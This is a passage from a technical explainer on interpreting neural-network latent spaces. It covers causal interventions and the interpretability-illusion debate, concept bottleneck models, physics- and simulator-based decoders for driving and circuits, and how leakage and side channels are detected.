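At 10 and 25 steps, every average was above 1, so predicting no response would have been more accurate. An ignored edit would score exactly 1, so the edits did affect the models, but the response had the wrong size or direction. For example, if the true response is 2 units, responses of 5 and −1 units both score 1.5.

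The models were much better at predicting unedited motion 10 steps ahead. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the pendulum stays still, they averaged between 0.38 and 0.64. In six of the seven settings, they clearly beat a method that looks up the most similar stored state. A model can evidently follow a trajectory fairly well without the chosen part of the vector working like the pendulum's state. At 25 steps, the models were not significantly better than assuming no motion in any setting, so the large errors there may have little to do with the edits.

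Francisco and colleagues caution that the relevant dynamics could be encoded nonlinearly or lie outside the subspace they edited. If a model encoded the state nonlinearly, the affine map could give the wrong state even when the model responded correctly. The test is also harsh because both the fitting of the map and the edits used states far from any in the training data, such as unusually fast rotation, where the models may have predicted badly. The results count against this map and this subspace, but they don't show that TD-MPC2 failed to learn how a pendulum moves.

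### Edits that create the effect they are meant to detect

A successful intervention can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce exactly the expected output through a route the model never normally uses. This can happen when the swap is along the sum of a disconnected direction, whose value differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant direction, whose value could affect the output but is the same for all ordinary inputs. The swap turns the difference in the disconnected direction into a change in the dormant one.

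Suppose the driving model had a fourth coordinate, z4, that is 0 for every driver, and its action were a = 0.5·z2 + 18·z4. An analyst swaps the component along (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 between two drivers whose preferred gaps differ by 1. Their z3 values differ by 0.1 and their z4 values are the same, so the swap adds 0.05 to both coordinates. The action rises by 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which is the change expected from a difference of 1 in preferred gap. But the preference normally affects the action through z2, which the swap doesn't change. Swapping z3 or z4 by itself wouldn't change the action.

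Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that first name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John handing something over. The right next word is the name that appears only once, "Mary". They used alignment search to find two directions that represent the order of the names. One was in the hidden activations of an MLP layer (a block that processes each position in the text separately). Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong name in the model's scores. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

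| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that the next step of the computation discards, and swapping the whole layer doesn't produce that effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the layer learned. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which a signal can't bypass, and supporting each result with other evidence.

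Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagree that these directions are illusions. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so one that removes nearly half of the preference still matters. Wu and colleagues answer that this measure can show a large effect when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by half but the answer stays the same. They also object to a factual-recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which invites overfitting.

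Wu and colleagues object mainly to the check itself. In a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, an input x produces three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·h2 + h3, so the third number carries the signal. With x = 1 for the base and 5 for the source, swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues first remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the swap raises the output only to 1.8, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under this check.

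The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, gives the full 5. The illusory direction in the same network then also gives 5, so the check can't distinguish the two. This weakens the check as a general rule, but the whole-layer swap and the random weights also support the GPT-2 result. Both groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues obtained an interchange accuracy of 70%.

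Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat this as one instance of a wider problem: edits often produce vectors that the model never computes by itself. They found such vectors with three common methods, including alignment search. Copying only values that occur naturally, as Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues did on Llama-2-7B, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. For example, suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original vectors are natural.

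In the driving example, swapping z2 between drivers with very different gaps produces a combination of z2 and z3 that no real driver has. This does no harm because the rest of the model doesn't use z3. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which such a combination does do harm. They subtract the average vector of class B from that of class A and add the difference to the B vectors, which changes the network's output to A. In one of the two cases, the output changes only because the edit activates a hidden unit that stays off for every natural input from either class. With yes-or-no labels, this difference of averages is the separate regression's direction, so the edit that works perfectly in the driving example can also mislead.

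One remedy is to penalise unnatural vectors while learning the direction. Grant and colleagues pulled each edited vector towards the average of natural vectors with the same parameter values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, this reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. These directions also worked better on classes not used in the fitting. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out, and an edit that seems harmless in one context may change the output in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far the edited vectors are from natural ones and repeating each intervention in different contexts.

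## Making the model run on the readable parameters

Interventions are necessary because nothing in an ordinary model's design ties its output to the readable parameters. A designer who controls the architecture can create that tie by putting the parameters between the input and the output. A forward map is only a side branch:

input → latent vector → output

latent vector → parameters

The alternative puts the parameters on the path:

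input → latent vector → parameters → output

ALINet's parameter branch is also a side branch, even though it trains together with the encoder. Unlike deleting a side branch, deleting the parameters on the path would leave the last stage with no input. The last stage may still give a parameter zero weight, so being on the path doesn't guarantee that every parameter affects the output.

The driving example is easy to rebuild this way. The encoder outputs the preferred gap θ = 10·z3, and the action is 0.9·θ. Raising the gap by 1 now raises the action by 0.9 by construction. However, without the distraction n, the rebuilt model reproduces only 81% of the variance in the original model's actions, as in the round-trip test.

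### Rudin's argument against separate explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made a well-known case for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The target is an explanation in the form of a separate model that imitates a black box. Such explanations, Rudin writes, "must be wrong":

1. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box.
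2. An explanation that can't replace the black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs.
3. Users generally don't know which inputs those are, so an explanation that is right 90% of the time gives them little reason to trust it in any one case.

Even a model that imitated a black box perfectly would not show how the black box works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race, and would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions".

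Rudin also denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. For example, three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin makes the claim about accuracy most strongly for data whose columns already have a meaning, but the entries of a long latent vector don't.

The argument shows that an approximation has errors, but not that they are too large for every purpose. A judge who relies on an explanation of one defendant's score needs that explanation to be right, but an engineer who uses a forward map to decide what to test next can tolerate some errors, especially after measuring how large they are and where they occur.

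### A decoder made of motion equations

An early design replaced the trained decoder with equations. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, called it the Descriptive Variational Autoencoder. Its encoder receives three seconds of motion from a car and up to eight neighbours on a highway, and outputs three numbers. The decoder uses them to compute the car's path over the next five seconds:

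forward distance = v₀t + ½pt²

sideways distance = w·[S(k(t − 2.5)) − S(−2.5k)]

Here v₀ is the current speed and S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is an S-shaped curve. The latent numbers are the acceleration p, the size and direction of the sideways movement w, and the logarithm of its steepness k. With w = 3.5 and k = 2, the car ends up 3.45 metres to the left, roughly one lane over.

Training needs no labels for p, w or k. It compares the computed path with the real one and adjusts the encoder to reduce the error, so the equations determine what p, w and k mean.

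The model was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary variational autoencoder with the same encoder, and it had 30,020 adjustable weights compared with the ordinary version's 214,613. In 95% of test cases, its sideways error was at most about 2.85 metres, which is most of a lane's width. Neumeier and colleagues did not compare the model with the best predictors of the time.

The readable parameters also make it possible to check predictions with simple rules. A value of w beyond ±8 is unrealistic on a highway, so a monitor can reject it without examining the path. Thresholds on w and k classified manoeuvres as left, right or straight ahead with an average accuracy of 76%.

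The equations define what each number does, but they don't always determine its value. When k is small, the path is nearly straight and depends mainly on the product of w and k. For example, the paths for w = 3.5 with k = 0.25 and w = 7 with k = 0.125 never differ by more than 3 centimetres, so a gentle drift of about a metre could come with either value of w. The equations can't describe a car that brakes and then speeds up. They also don't make it any clearer how the encoder arrives at a value.

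### A latent space that matches a simulator's inputs

Some processes have no convenient equations but have a simulator. In *SimVAE*, Srivastava, Gutfreund and colleagues (2019) trained a decoder G to copy the simulator S, so that G(z) ≈ S(z) for the simulator's inputs z. They then trained an encoder E to make G(E(x)) ≈ x for each simulated output x. The encoder was never given the correct inputs, but it learned to infer them because the decoder reproduces x only when it gets suitable values.

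The two stages matter because training an encoder requires gradients that many simulators don't supply but a neural copy does. Comparing outputs also keeps the encoder from averaging inputs that give the same output, which direct regression would do.

One of the simulators used with SimVAE computed the response of an electrical circuit from its resistance, inductance and capacitance. Halving the resistance and inductance while doubling the capacitance leaves the response unchanged, so no encoder can recover the three values from the response. The response does determine the circuit's resonant frequency and its quality factor, which describes the sharpness of the resonance. When calculated from SimVAE's estimates, these matched the true values with an R² of 0.99 for the frequency and 0.97 for the quality factor. An engineer can therefore change the model's "resistance" coordinate and see the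 effect of changing a resistance, but the coordinate's value is not a measurement of the real resistor.

Srivastava and colleagues say that extra latent variables with no assigned meaning could improve the fit. Such variables would also let information bypass the named ones.

### A concept layer in a trained planner

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) modified a working planner so that it chooses trajectories using named concepts. The original planner generates 146 candidate trajectories, computes a latent vector for each, and follows the one its last layer scores highest. Their method, CW-Net, replaces that last layer with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new layer that computes the score from the concepts alone. They trained only these two parts, to predict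 concept labels and to choose the same trajectories as the original planner.

CW-Net's results on a driving benchmark differed from the original planner's by at most 1.3%. It recognised the concepts poorly, with an average accuracy of 54% and an average precision of 23%, so most of its detections were false.

A label such as "at an intersection" is true or false of the whole scene, so it can't help rank 146 trajectories within that scene. CW-Net still chose the original planner's trajectory about 94% of the time, so its concept scores probably contain finer information about each trajectory that isn't part of the named concepts.

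Kenny and colleagues then tested the display in a real car on private roads. In each of three situations, it led the safety driver to reconsider a first guess:

- The car kept stopping before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the reading fell and the car drove on.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone while the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked. It stopped at the same place after the team removed the cone.
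- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious. A later analysis found that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen trajectories that would have caused a collision, and that a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

In the parked-vehicle test, the original planner drove the car while the concept classifier ran beside it as a side branch. The classifier's reading was useful because it suggested an experiment the driver could carry out immediately. This supports the reply to Rudin, since the explanation was not guaranteed to be faithful and still led to the right answer. The cyclist reading alone was weak evidence, because the classifier missed 58% of the scenes with cyclists in held-out data.

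In an online study, 120 people watched videos of the three situations and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Those who saw CW-Net's explanation averaged 3.37, and those who saw a generic sentence averaged 5.46. The study also included a fourth situation, but Kenny and colleagues dropped it after finding that the planner's trajectory generator, not the displayed concept, had caused the braking. The explanation had significantly changed ratings there too, so the ratings measure how persuasive an explanation is, not whether it is correct.

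### Driving agents with weights on named rewards

In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) let engineers set the behaviour of simulated road users by giving each agent four latent numbers, which represent weights on safety, staying on the road, low speed and low acceleration. Raising the low-speed weight makes an agent slower, because the reward penalises speed.

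The weights for training come from a formula. For each recorded driver, Lu and colleagues add up the rewards on one channel over time, subtract the average for the same map context, and standardise the result to get a return G. The weight b starts with a standard Gaussian distribution, which they multiply by e^(bG) to favour weights that agree with the return. Since

−b²/2 + bG = −(b − G)²/2 + G²/2,

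the result is a Gaussian with mean G and variance 1. Training draws b from it at random, so about half the variance of the training weights is noise.

A driver stuck in a queue would get a high weight on low speed, even if that driver prefers to go faster, so Lu and colleagues don't claim that the weights are a driver's true preferences. They train a generator to produce trajectories from the weights, the map and the agent's recent motion. The weights can therefore affect the trajectories, but they don't determine them alone.

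The table shows how much each return changed when Lu and colleagues set its weight to 1. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the generator's outputs with and without the weights. The last column shows how much the raw returns vary among recorded drivers.

| Weight | Change, weight alone | Change with guidance | Standard deviation among drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.29 | 0.66 | 19.4 |
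| Staying on the road | 0.24 | 0.61 | 33.6 |
| Low speed | 3.21 | 8.15 | 12.9 |
| Low acceleration | 4.19 | 8.76 | 5.2 |

The speed weight has a clear effect, but the changes in safety and staying on the road are tiny compared with the ordinary variation. The acceleration result is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues also list a change of 4.77 for the unsteered baseline, which they describe as near zero.

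A large change can also be a bad sign. In an early version, the speed return rose by 51.3 because 76% of the agents barely moved. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Raising the weight for staying on the road increases the return only when the return is measured relative to the scene average. The return falls by 0.12 when measured by the plain off-road penalty and hardly changes when measured by distance from the lane centre, so an engineer could not rely on this weight to keep agents on the road.

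The agents scored 0.71 on a standard test of realism, compared with 0.79 for the best system and 0.83 for recorded traffic. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to errors that accumulate over eight seconds, so it isn't clear how much of it comes from using the named weights.

### The cost in accuracy and labels

The loss in performance is clearer in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model predicts named attributes of a photograph, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that such a model identified 47.6% of birds correctly with only 22 attributes, and that a version with 500 additional unnamed coordinates identified 73.3%.

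A longer list of attributes recovers most of the difference. With 112 attributes of the same birds, the standard models in Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached 67% to 68%. Park's own model, which also learns which attributes tend to occur together, reached 72.4%.

The longer list requires more labels, about 1.3 million for the 11,788 photographs. The new model's accuracy fell only to 70.8% when Park removed half of the training labels at random, but it fell to 65.6% with 70% missing. The Descriptive Variational Autoencoder avoids this labeling by using equations, though someone has to know the right ones.

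### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a named coordinate contains information beyond what its name implies. Suppose the rebuilt driving model has a single coordinate called "gap", and training rewards it mainly for reproducing the original actions and only slightly for matching the true gap. The coordinate will then become a copy of the action, scaled to resemble the gap as closely as possible:

gap coordinate = 0.81θ + 0.39n

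The coordinate predicts the true gap with an R² of 0.81, and the model reproduces every action perfectly. But raising the coordinate by 1 raises the action by 1.11 instead of 0.9. If an engineer replaces the coordinate with the driver's true gap, the model reproduces only 77% of the variance in actions, down from 100%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes information about the task from information about other concepts. Leakage about the task is present when a predicted concept Ĉ has more mutual information with the answer Y than the true concept C does:

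I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the driving example, the leaky coordinate predicts the action perfectly, while the true gap predicts it with an R² of 0.81. In the paper's experiments, when training gave the concept labels very little weight, a single concept very strongly predicted both the answer and another concept.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 limits how much extra information it can carry, and training the concepts separately from the task removes the training pressure to include it. In Park's experiments, rounding lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on three sets of photographs. But if the concepts and the task are trained together, even a rounded concept can leak extra information, because training may favour a wrong value that helps to predict the answer.

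Correcting the concepts at test time can expose the problem. Park tested this on a "label-free" model, whose concept scores come from an image–text network instead of human labels. When Park set 50 of the 143 concepts to their true values, the model's accuracy on small photographs of ten kinds of object fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while a standard model with rounded concepts improved from 86.8% to 89.3%. Part of the fall may come from how Park converted yes-or-no answers into the continuous scores the label-free model uses.

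### Side channels and how to detect them

A side channel is a set of unnamed coordinates that feeds into the output alongside the named ones. It can restore lost accuracy, but the model may then rely on it without using the named ones. The table compares four versions of the rebuilt driving model. Percentages are shares of the original action's variance.

| Coordinates available | Reproduced | Effect of raising the gap by 1 | Reproduced with the true gap | Reproduced with the side channel averaged |
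|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 81% | 0.9 | 81% | – |
| Leaky gap only | 100% | 1.11 | 77% | – |
| Gap, with n as side channel | 100% | 0.9 | 100% | 81% |
| Gap, with z2 as side channel | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the last version, the action is 0.5·z2, as in the original model. The gap is on the diagram's path but has no effect, so the analyst again has a parameter that can be decoded but isn't used. Changing the gap while holding the side channel fixed reveals this, but supplying the true gap doesn't, because the output stays correct. Replacing the side channel with its average then shows how much of the behaviour the named coordinates can produce without it.

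Espinosa Zarlenga found the same failure in bird classifiers. Several models with side channels or leaky concepts hardly responded when someone corrected their attributes. The remedy was an extra training loss that measures the final answer's error when every attribute has its true value. With this loss, the model with 500 unnamed coordinates responded to corrections and kept its accuracy of 73.3%. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights were on the same attributes as in the model without a side channel, up from 2.0 without the loss.

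Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is harmless, and even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is convincing for control, since a user's corrections have the right effect, but less so for explanation, because much of the accuracy still comes from coordinates that nobody can interpret. The remedy also relies on networks tending to learn the simplest solution, which is to use the attribute they are given. It would not fix the last driving model, which already makes no error when given the true gap.

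A coordinate can also respond correctly but measure its attribute poorly. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the extra loss to an ordinary network without training any coordinate to predict an attribute. The network responded to corrections, but its coordinates ranked photographs with an attribute above those without it 81% of the time, compared with about 94% for the concept models.

Other tests check for leakage without changing the model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains two simple classifiers on the few concepts least relevant to the answer, one with the concepts' true values and one with the model's predictions. If the classifier trained on predictions is more accurate, the predictions contain information about the answer that the true values lack. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*,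 estimate this extra information directly, but find that the estimate's stability depends on the classifier used to obtain it.

A low leakage score can't rule out a side channel. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 for leakage about the task, compared with 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The design could predict the answer from the image without needing the concepts, so the concepts contained almost no extra information.
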